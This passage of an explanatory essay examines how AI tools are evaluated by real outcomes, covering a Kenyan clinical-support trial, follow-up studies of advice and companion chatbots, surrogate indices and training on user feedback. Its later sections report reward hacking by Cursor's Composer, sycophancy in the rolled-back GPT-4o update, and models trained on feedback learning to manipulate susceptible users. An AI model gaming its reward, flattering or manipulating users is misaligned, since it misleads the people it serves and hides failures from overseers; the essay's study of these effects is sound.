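
That makes about 157,000 patients across the two groups. The trial needs more than that because it randomises officers, and patients who see the same officer provide partly overlapping information. The researchers had multiplied their sample size by 1.5 to allow for this, which here would bring the total to about 235,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The number depends on how small a benefit the trial is meant to detect, but any of these trials would be many times larger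 than the one in Kenya.

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a fall of 0.2 percentage points takes 25 times as many patients as detecting a fall of one point. If AI Consult reduced failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial the size of the Kenyan one would show a statistically significant benefit only about one time in ten. The Kenyan trial's null result is therefore roughly what we would expect whether the tool has a small benefit or none.

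A benefit that small could still be worth having. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so a reduction of 0.2 percentage points would prevent about 800 treatment failures. The model costs about four cents per patient, or $16,000 a year, which is $20 for each failure prevented. That figure excludes the cost of building the software and coaching staff, as well as the officers' time. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, though both groups in the later trial had a median of 11 minutes.

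The trial's adjusted estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. In the earlier phone calls, about five fewer patients per 1,000 had said they were no better. The two studies measured different things and neither result was statistically significant, but together they make a small benefit somewhat more likely than no effect.

### Why better records may not have meant healthier patients

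Computer systems that advise clinicians had a similar problem before language models. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, a 2011 review, covered 55 randomised trials. Of the trials that measured the process of care, such as whether doctors ordered the right tests, 52% found an improvement, compared with 31% of the trials that measured patients' outcomes.

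Most patients at Penda recover whatever the officer does. About 60% of patients in the trial had a fever or infection, and 98% of those treated without AI Consult had no treatment failure. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even much better clinical reasoning may make little difference to outcomes in such cases.

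Most of the errors raters found were therefore not making patients visibly worse. In the first study, raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult. They were instructed to count prescribing a broader antibiotic than necessary as a treatment error. This can encourage drug resistance, but it will rarely make that patient ill within two weeks. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a group that works on improving diagnosis, warns that unusually high error rates and a non-standard measure may have inflated the results.

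AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits by the raters' count. If it did the same in the trial, and the estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 is right, it prevented one failure for about every 14 errors it prevented. This calculation is rough because it combines two studies, but it suggests that a typical error had little effect on the patient.

The tool also seems to have helped less with some of the mistakes most likely to matter. The table shows how often raters found particular faults in the first study.

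| Fault in the record | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Key details of the patient's history missing | 69.1% | 58.9% |
| Advice or follow-up plan missing | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| Inappropriate medicine prescribed | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| Main diagnosis probably wrong | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Relevant additional diagnosis missing | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Needed medicine missing | 14.7% | 14.1% |
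| Wrong dose | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Needed escalation of care missing | 11.1% | 10.7% |

The differences were statistically significant in the first four rows but not in the last four. Officers in the two groups failed almost equally often to arrange urgent hospital care for children who needed it, a fault that may put a child in danger. Even the missing diagnosis of anaemia in OpenAI's example is a type of fault that was no less common with the tool.

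Raters may also have credited better notes rather than better care. The physician panel reviewed 2,000 visits from the trial, and when officers had AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for diagnoses and 71% higher for treatment plans. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so raters may sometimes have been grading the model's words. A sensible follow-up plan in the record helps the patient only if the officer explains it.

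More specific checks found little change in what officers did. Among feverish patients, 76% got antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it. Officers diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked with the tool and 5.5% without it, and chance could easily explain the difference. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which better note-taking alone would not explain. The ratings probably reflect some improvement in care as well as better notes.

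The 14-day measure was also coarse. It counted a lingering cough and a death each as one failure, and it didn't distinguish patients who recovered in three days from those who took ten. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking the baby's heart, and Njeri heard a murmur that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. If Njeri had sent the baby home, the defect might not have caused a treatment failure within two weeks, but finding it may matter a great deal later. Njeri says the murmur would otherwise have gone unheard. This is more believable than most such claims because the alert came before Njeri listened to the heart, but one case can't show how often the tool makes such a difference.

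Finally, the advice wasn't always good, and officers didn't always follow it. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. More worryingly, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from 2024 that used an earlier version of the tool and found harmful recommendations in 115, of which 67 ended up in the officer's final notes. In 118 visits, the tool fully removed a risk in the officer's original notes. Harm from bad advice could have cancelled out some of the benefit, though Penda had redesigned the tool by the time of the trial.

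AI Consult's model, GPT-4o, is now old, having first been released by OpenAI in May 2024. The company says the first study used a version from August 2024, while the trial's report describes a "May 2025 release". Current models would probably catch more errors and give less harmful advice. But a better model can't improve the outcome for patients who would have recovered anyway, and it can help the others only if the officer acts on its advice.

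## Following people after they have used an AI assistant

Patients at Penda never saw AI Consult's advice, but many people now take their problems straight to an AI assistant. Researchers have to contact these people again to find out whether they end up better off. Several teams have done this, after waiting between a week and a year.

### How a follow-up study works

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant helps people who sleep badly. Before they use the assistant, the company asks them how they slept over the past week. Without this baseline, it would later have to rely on their memories of how they used to sleep, and memory misled the students who took the study skills class. The company then chooses at random who gets the assistant's advice, so that people whose sleep would have improved anyway are as likely as anyone else to end up in the comparison group.

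The study's conclusions depend on what the comparison group does in the meantime. If its members do nothing, any difference could come from the advice, from 20 minutes of attention or from expecting to feel better. If they chat with the same assistant about football, the difference is due to the advice, but the study can't show whether either conversation was better than none. If the company gives them an older version of the assistant, the study can show whether the update is an improvement, but not whether either version helps.

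Asking people several times, perhaps the same evening, a week later and a month later, shows whether a benefit lasts. But people's answers also change because they get used to an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Some used a version that had information about them from a survey or earlier conversations, and others used one that didn't. Over the five days, changes in how competent, useful and close the model seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation. Without the second group for comparison, the researchers might have attributed those changes to personalisation.

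Finally, the company has to keep people answering its surveys. Attrition, the loss of participants between one round of a study and the next, does the most damage when it differs between groups. If people who weren't helped by the advice stop replying while the comparison group keeps replying, the assistant will look better than it is. Random assignment can't prevent this, because people drop out after they are assigned. Researchers can pay participants to answer later surveys, send reminders, and check whether the people who left differed at the start of the study from those who stayed.

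### Advice that people followed without feeling better

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, for the study reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. Most then discussed a problem of their own with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A randomly chosen one in nine talked to it about a hobby or interest instead.

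Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. But so did 59.5% of the hobby group, because GPT-4o gives advice about hobbies too. The difference of 16 percentage points better indicates the extra influence of personal advice, though nobody checked what people had done.

Right after the conversation, participants had rated how concrete, safe, surprising and personally valuable the advice was, among other qualities, and said whether they intended to follow it. Those who intended to follow it were more likely to report doing so, as were those who found it surprising. After accounting for these answers, ratings of personal value did not help predict whether people followed the advice. A developer who wants an early sign that people will use advice should therefore ask what they plan to do, as well as what they think of it.

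The researchers combined about 90 questions on mood, sleep, physical symptoms, relationships and work into a single well-being score. One unit is roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ. Immediately after the conversation, the change in well-being was 0.09 units less favourable for people who had discussed a problem than for those who had discussed hobbies (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). This may reflect the brief lift people got from talking about hobbies rather than harm from the advice. At the follow-up, the difference was only 0.02 (95% interval 0.07 worse to 0.04 better).

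Participants also answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" On average, the two groups answered similarly. People who reported following the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and their well-being had improved more. But both patterns were just as strong in the hobby group. If the company had surveyed only people who discussed a problem, it could have concluded that following the advice made them feel better. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better anyway.

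Without the hobby group for comparison, someone could easily have blamed the advice for worsening participants' mental health. On short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, about 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse between the first session and the follow-up, but the rates were very similar in every group.

### Is well-being a fair test of one conversation?

An assistant has helped someone who asked about a sore knee and now does the right exercises, even if their answers about loneliness and work stay the same. The average gain can also be small when a few people benefit a lot. If one person in ten gained 0.4 standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average gain would be 0.04, which is at the edge of what the trial could rule out.

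A fairer test of the advice would be to ask people about the problem they brought, such as whether their knee hurts less or whether they applied for the job. The hobby group had also chosen a topic and answered questions about it, so the researchers could have asked both groups how things had turned out.

Measuring general well-being is a reasonable way to test the broader claim that talking to a chatbot about your problems leaves you feeling better. The trial is good evidence that one conversation with GPT-4o doesn't improve well-being much, at least compared with talking about hobbies. It is much weaker evidence about whether the advice was good.

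### A month with a friendlier AI

One conversation may be too few to show how an assistant affects people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that strengthens or weakens a trait when added to the model's internal activity. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included joking, expressing emotion and confiding in the user. They randomly assigned each participant one of five versions, from very cold to very warm.

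After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions as more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Over the month, conversations with the warm versions left people in a slightly better mood, by about 2.5 points on average, but this benefit also shrank. People did not rate the warm versions as more helpful.

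At the end of the month, emotional health was the same in both groups, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Loneliness and social connection did not differ detectably either. But people who had used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in the future. A developer choosing between the versions after one day would have greatly overestimated how much more engaging people would later find the warm ones.

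The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics. At the end of the month, those who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, at the start of the month. Compared with this group, people who discussed their emotions for a month did no worse, while people who discussed politics did better. This suggests that the emotional conversations weren't harmful, but that people might have benefited from discussing something else. The evidence for this is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the single conversation or the full month.

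### Two chatbots with better results

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot called overit, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The chatbot talks with users for about 20 minutes to find a painful belief, such as that they will never find love again, and help them question it. The researchers randomly assigned 254 people who had been through a breakup either to use the chatbot or only to answer surveys.

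After seven days, distress had fallen by an average of 9.2 points among the chatbot's users and 3.7 points in the comparison group. The difference is 0.70 standard deviations, which is large for a single conversation. After about a month, distress had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, and the difference was 0.26 standard deviations. The gap narrowed because the comparison group improved further while the chatbot's users kept their gains. The chatbot may therefore have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway, which is still valuable to someone in distress.

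About a third of participants did not answer the seven-day survey. If the chatbot did nothing for the users who dropped out, their distress would have fallen by 3.7 points, as in the comparison group. The average fall among all chatbot users would then be 7.3 points, and the chatbot's advantage would shrink from about 5.6 points to 3.6. If the users who dropped out had got worse, the advantage would shrink further.

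In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported more mixed results for Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as complimenting a friend or writing down three good things. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either get the app or join a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations, and their loneliness had fallen faster. Their mindfulness held steady, while it declined in the waiting-list group. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

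The six positive results were each statistically significant by a fairly narrow margin, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them. Students' expectations might explain them, because students knew whether they had the app. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

| What people used | What the comparison group did | Answered the main follow-up | Result |
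|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for personal advice | Talked to GPT-4o about hobbies | 95% | No difference in well-being after 2–3 weeks |
| A warm version of Llama | Talked to a cold version | 89% | No difference in emotional or social health after 4 weeks |
| The breakup chatbot | Answered surveys only | 67% | Less distress after 7 days, with a smaller difference after a month |
| Flourish | Carried on as usual | 70–74% | More positive feelings and less loneliness after 6 weeks, but no change in depression, anxiety or stress |

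The benefits appeared only in the trials whose comparison groups had no chatbot. Perhaps any friendly conversation helps a little, and the content matters less than the designers hope. But overit and Flourish were built to provide such benefits, and the breakup trial measured the problem its chatbot was meant to solve, which could also explain the results. Menzel and colleagues suggest comparing overit with a chatbot that only offers support, to test whether questioning people's beliefs adds anything.

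### A year with Character.AI

All four trials ended within about six weeks. But in *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and invited them to answer again about a year later. Only 439 did. Nearly 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website where they had been recruited, so the researchers couldn't contact them.

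At the second survey, people who used the app more intensively or confided in it more tended to spend less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. The researchers take this to mean that AI companions displace human company. The associations were small, and they are hard to interpret because some participants dropped out and participants were not randomly assigned.

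At the first survey, the people who returned had used the app less intensively and had lower well-being than those who were lost. This kind of attrition can make average well-being appear to decline even if nobody's has changed. Suppose that half of 1,000 people rate their lives at six out of seven and the other half at four, for an average of five. A year later everyone would give the same rating, but only a quarter of the happier people and half of the less happy people answer, so the average falls to 4.7.

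Zhang and colleagues avoided this mistake by accounting for each person's earlier well-being. They also used a Heckman correction, which estimates from the first survey how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. But the correction can't fully account for reasons for leaving that the first survey didn't record. For example, if heavy users whose lives had improved were too busy to answer, the results would exaggerate the link between heavy use and low well-being.

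The study could not have shown that the app caused the lower well-being, even with a perfect response rate. Someone whose friends move away may see fewer people, feel worse and then turn to a chatbot. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell before or after people's use of the app rose. Participants had also been using Character.AI for more than a month when the study began, and half of them for over a year, so there was no baseline from before they started. The company may also have changed its chatbots during the study.

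The randomised trial of warmer and colder AI had none of these problems, and found no effect on social health. But it lasted four weeks, and people used the AI for a few minutes a day because researchers paid them to. The Character.AI study covers people who chose a companion and kept using it, so it is a good reason to run a longer trial that measures how much time people spend with others.

### Predicting a late outcome from early measures

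A developer that doesn't want to wait a year for an answer could use a surrogate index, the prediction from early measures that the Center for Global Development's playbook suggests. The economists Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed the method. Call the early measures S, the baseline facts about a person X, and the late outcome Y. The index is the average late outcome among people in older data with the same early measures and baseline facts:

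μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

Researchers then run a new experiment, collect only the early measures, and calculate the index for everyone in it:

estimated effect = average index with the help − average index without it

To see how this works, suppose an assistant's developer wants to know whether its letters get deposits back within six months, but has only two weeks. In its older data, 80% of tenants whose landlord replied within two weeks eventually recovered everything, compared with 40% of those whose landlord didn't. In the new experiment, 60% of tenants with a letter get a reply within two weeks, compared with 45% of tenants without one. The predictions are:

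With a letter: 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 40% = 64%

Without a letter: 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 40% = 58%

So the developer would estimate that the letter raises the chance of full recovery by six percentage points, five and a half months before it could measure the effect directly. A real index would combine several early measures. Athey and colleagues tested theirs on a job-training experiment in California and found that employment in the first six quarters could have been used in place of nine years of data.

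*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. One is that the experiment assigns the help at random, or as good as at random. Another is that the older data are comparable, meaning that early measures predict the late outcome in the same way for the people in the older data as for those in the experiment. A new law on deposits, for example, could change how early measures relate to the late outcome.

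The most demanding assumption is surrogacy, which means that once we know a person's early measures and baseline facts, also knowing whether they got the help must not improve our prediction of the late outcome. If the letter makes landlords reply quickly but angrily, a reply will be a weaker sign of a good outcome, and the index will overestimate the benefit. If it frightens them into paying without replying, the index will miss some of the benefit.

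Surrogacy can also fail when a hidden cause in the older data affects both the early measure and the late outcome. Organised tenants, for example, may chase their landlords for replies and also keep photographs of the clean oven. If the photographs get the money back, prompting more replies will achieve little. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden causes like this can lead researchers to overestimate late effects. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, the early measures improve while the late outcome gets worse.

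Online platforms have a lot of experience predicting long-term effects from early ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for instance, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. An early measurement of the outcome itself was often hard to improve on with a more elaborate index.

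The exceptions tended to involve quality. Facebook removed some of its safeguards against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Flattery from an assistant could plausibly have the same effect, increasing use at first and reducing it later. The platforms were also mostly predicting use and revenue, which may not reflect whether people are better off. To build an index that predicts whether people are better off, a developer would first have to follow one large group until the long-term outcome could be measured.

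### Could a developer do this?

Money isn't the main obstacle. The Google DeepMind study paid $20 an hour, plus a $4 bonus for finishing. Each person had five sessions averaging 26 minutes and an initial survey of about the same length, so payments were roughly $56 per person, or $56,000 for 992 people, before staff time and recruitment fees. Detecting a small benefit takes far more people, but large developers have plenty of users. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users already run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and at least seven platforms have tested single changes for three months or longer.

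A developer could keep a random group of users on the old version of an assistant, give the rest the new one, and ask both groups a month later how their problems turned out. This would show which version helps more, which is usually what the developer has to decide. A comparison group without any assistant would be harder to find, since people can use a competitor's.

Follow-up also requires the developer to link later answers to what people asked about, which might be a debt, an illness or an affair. Someone else could see a notification that mentions a user's divorce. The developer could ask permission at the end of a conversation, let people choose when and how to hear from it, and word the later message so that it reveals nothing about the conversation. It should also let people change their minds. Participants in the DeepMind study could have all their data deleted once the researchers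 had explained what the study was for.

Protecting privacy can make the data worse. The Flourish researchers chose not to collect usage records, so students copied the figures from the app themselves. In the GPT-4o trial, the researchers told people before they agreed to take part that their conversations would be stored only in the institute's secure system, and could then analyse the transcripts.

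The people who agree to be followed will differ from those who don't. In the Character.AI study, the strongest predictor of returning was how many tasks someone had previously completed on Prolific, so the second survey over-represented experienced survey-takers. The breakup chatbot worked only on iPhones. A developer that surveyed its own users would not need a paid panel, but most users would probably ignore the request. It would learn more by choosing 1,000 users at random and following up persistently, with payment and reminders, than by sending a prompt to a million and hearing only from those who chose to answer. Persistent follow-up worked in the Penda trial, where researchers kept track of nearly all the patients.

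The hardest problem to solve, as with FarmerChat, is that a developer may replace the model before the results come out. The GPT-4o trial took place in July 2025 using a version from May 2024, and the results came out in November 2025.

Many requests don't need a long follow-up. A programmer knows within minutes whether the code runs, and a tenant may know within a month whether the deposit came back. An AI developer could start with these requests and keep the longest follow-ups for uses such as companionship, where harm may build slowly.

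A follow-up study could also examine traits that outlast any particular model. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the moderately warm version that produced the most attachment in their trial. That trial used an older and smaller model, but its results can still help a developer decide how warm to make the next assistant.

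## Training assistants on what recipients report

Follow-up studies use people's reports to judge an assistant. A developer can also train the assistant on reports by turning each one into a reward, a number the model learns to increase. In the standard method, the reward comes from a preference model trained on raters' choices. Several companies now add signals from their own users, some of which users give unintentionally.

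### From a report to a reward

The table lists the main signals, roughly from the quickest to the slowest.

| What the user does | How it becomes a reward | Who never gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs up or thumbs down | A model learns to predict the click and scores new answers by its prediction | People who don't bother to click, probably including most who are mildly satisfied |
| Adds a heart or another reaction | The same, with a reaction counting as 1 and no reaction as 0 | People who got a useful but unexciting answer |
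| Corrects the assistant in a later message | A model labels the message as pleased or displeased, or works out which words the user objected to | People who give up, and people who don't notice the mistake |
| Comes back another day | The developer favours versions that bring more people back | People with a single problem, however well the assistant solved it |
| Answers a survey | A model learns to predict the answers | People who are too busy, or who have already left |
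| Rates the help weeks later | The developer credits the rating to the earlier conversations | People the developer can't reach, and people who have forgotten the conversation |

Most answers get no clear verdict from the user. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from the WildChat collection. About 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% criticised it and only 1% praised it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's assistant give a heart to only about 0.1% of its messages. If a developer learned only from follow-up messages, the clear opinions it got would be mostly complaints, which hearts can't express. A tenant who copies the letter into an email and closes the app leaves neither a message nor a heart, whether or not the deposit comes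 back.

### Learning from corrections

A correction is more useful than a click because it shows what was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of someone who wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies with a whole sentence, and the user complains. The researchers then show the same model the question with the complaint attached, and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its first answer. The reward for each word is

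log [ P(word | question and complaint) / P(word | question) ]

If the complaint cuts a word's probability from 50% to 5%, the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to write that word in similar situations. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call this learning in hindsight, but the user's next message usually arrives before the help has had any consequences. The tenant may ask for a firmer tone within a minute, before the landlord has read anything.

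The researchers trained four small open models on about 14,000 real conversations. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions, and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test in which a model judge compares answers to general questions with a baseline's. A smaller model gained eight points on the second test but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding questions. Gains were smaller when the researchers picked conversations at random instead of picking ones that contained feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also had mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Using the content of users' feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

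Peng and colleagues used later messages to train a preference model instead. They labelled about 186,000 answers on a four-step scale, from rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained the model to predict the label. On a test in which an attractive style can hide a wrong answer, it picked the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional preference models. On a more general test it scored 86.0%, well below the best conventional model's 95.1%. Data from more users also produced better preference models, even when the number of examples stayed the same. The labels involve some guesswork, because the researchers counted a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, and a confused user might ask one too.

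Some users also complained when the assistant had correctly refused a dangerous request. The researchers found and corrected about 572 such labels, or 0.3% of the data. Without that correction, a smaller version of their preference model favoured the correct refusal in only 28.5% of test cases, compared with 90.4% with it. Recipients who want help hurting others won't count that harm in their ratings.

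Programmers provide firmer evidence, because code they keep has usually survived some use. Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, trained a model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar method for Composer, the company's model for larger coding tasks. After training, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

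Composer also learned some reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the job better. The company had been discarding cases with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to do undetected among real users, because they are trying to get things done. That is plausible for broken code, but people have less reason to complain about flattery.

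### What Meta's assistant learned from hearts

Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a message would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama-based assistant that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to this prediction. The rest of the reward came from a safety score and a helpfulness score, both based on expert raters' choices. Real users sent each version at least a million prompts.

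| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts were still rare after the 28% increase, at about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The biggest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished talking. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model had learned to say goodbye without first having the kind of conversation that leads users to give a heart.

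The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the aggressive version. That score predicts what expert raters would prefer, so the fall doesn't prove that users got less help. But the model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

A user's rating of the letter depends partly on how good the letter is and partly on what else in the response pleases them, such as praise for their draft or confidence that the landlord will pay. The reward combines these into one number. Training reinforces whatever raises that number, and praise is easier to produce than a better letter.

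Training can also make a small bias much larger. Developers usually train a model to raise its reward while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. If training did this perfectly, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to

old probability × e^(s/β)

Here s is the preference model's score, and β sets how heavily training penalises change. Suppose the tenant is wrong about the law and the assistant initially agrees half the time. When people are shown one answer that agrees with the tenant and one that corrects the tenant, 60% prefer the one that agrees. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that preference into a score gap of 0.405. If β is 1, the trained assistant will agree 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, it will agree 98% of the time, although 40% of people preferred the correction.

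Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mechanism more generally in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard training method. To a first approximation, it makes a model more sycophantic if answers that endorse the user's stated belief score higher on average than answers that don't. In their experiments, such gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty would not remove sycophancy the model already had.

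The same argument applies when the people comparing the answers aren't users. A hired rater has no pride in the user's draft, but may still take agreement with the user as a sign of quality. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in which raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. A model judge trained on such raters' choices can learn the same preference. *Via Negativa* concludes that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. That seems too strong, because a rater who looks up the deposit rules can mark down an answer that gets them wrong, but replacing users with raters won't solve the problem by itself.

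Researchers had seen the danger of training on users' feedback before it caused a public failure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who were susceptible to it while behaving normally with others, a pattern that an average rating could easily hide.

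### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was one of several changes in the update. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

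OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and its other tests looked good. In an A/B test, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well.

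OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the problem on giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Other users noticed the sycophancy almost immediately and complained in public about absurd flattery. They may not have been typical, but they could explain what was wrong, which users can't do through a click or a return visit.

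In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with users who tire of flattery, but not with those who never do. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested that the newer model was cold. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people might still be using the old one every day. Their loyalty could mean that they valued something OpenAI's tests overlooked, or that they had become attached to a model that served them badly.

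### Thumbs up for the wrong conversations

Anthropic's study of disempowerment, published in January 2026, suggests that the problem goes beyond one faulty update. Sharma and colleagues drew on more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had chosen to rate. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and all three types received an above-average share of thumbs up.

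The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average. When they seemed to have acted against their own values, or to have made a judgement that wasn't really theirs, ratings were well below average. Users in those conversations often expressed regret, so they had already realised that something was wrong. Developers can therefore use a thumbs down to find harm that the user has noticed, but a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy theory may give a thumbs up.

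These ratings cover whole conversations, so they don't show whether users liked the distorting part or how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People may just enjoy being told what to do.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model would do better than raw clicks. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that could disempower the user, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the ones it scored highest. These contained about the same share of disempowering replies as the full set, so the model neither favoured such replies, as users apparently did, nor selected against them.

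### Rewarding the forecast or the result

An assistant can also please people by making them too optimistic about what will happen. When the tenant rates a letter before sending it, they are partly predicting whether the landlord will pay, and the assistant can influence that prediction. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing evaluators what happened next before asking for a rating. They simulate the consequences because real ones can be slow to arrive and are sometimes harmful.

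In a simplified version of their argument, U(a, s) is the benefit to a user who takes action a when the facts are s. At the end of the conversation the user doesn't know the facts but has beliefs about them, b. An immediate rating reflects

foresight value = E[U(a, s)], with s drawn from b

In RLHS, a simulator supplies the facts from its own distribution, P, without seeing what the assistant said. The rating then reflects

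hindsight value = E[U(a, s)], with s drawn from P

An assistant can raise the foresight value by leading the user to a better action or by making the user's beliefs more optimistic, but only a better action can raise the hindsight value.

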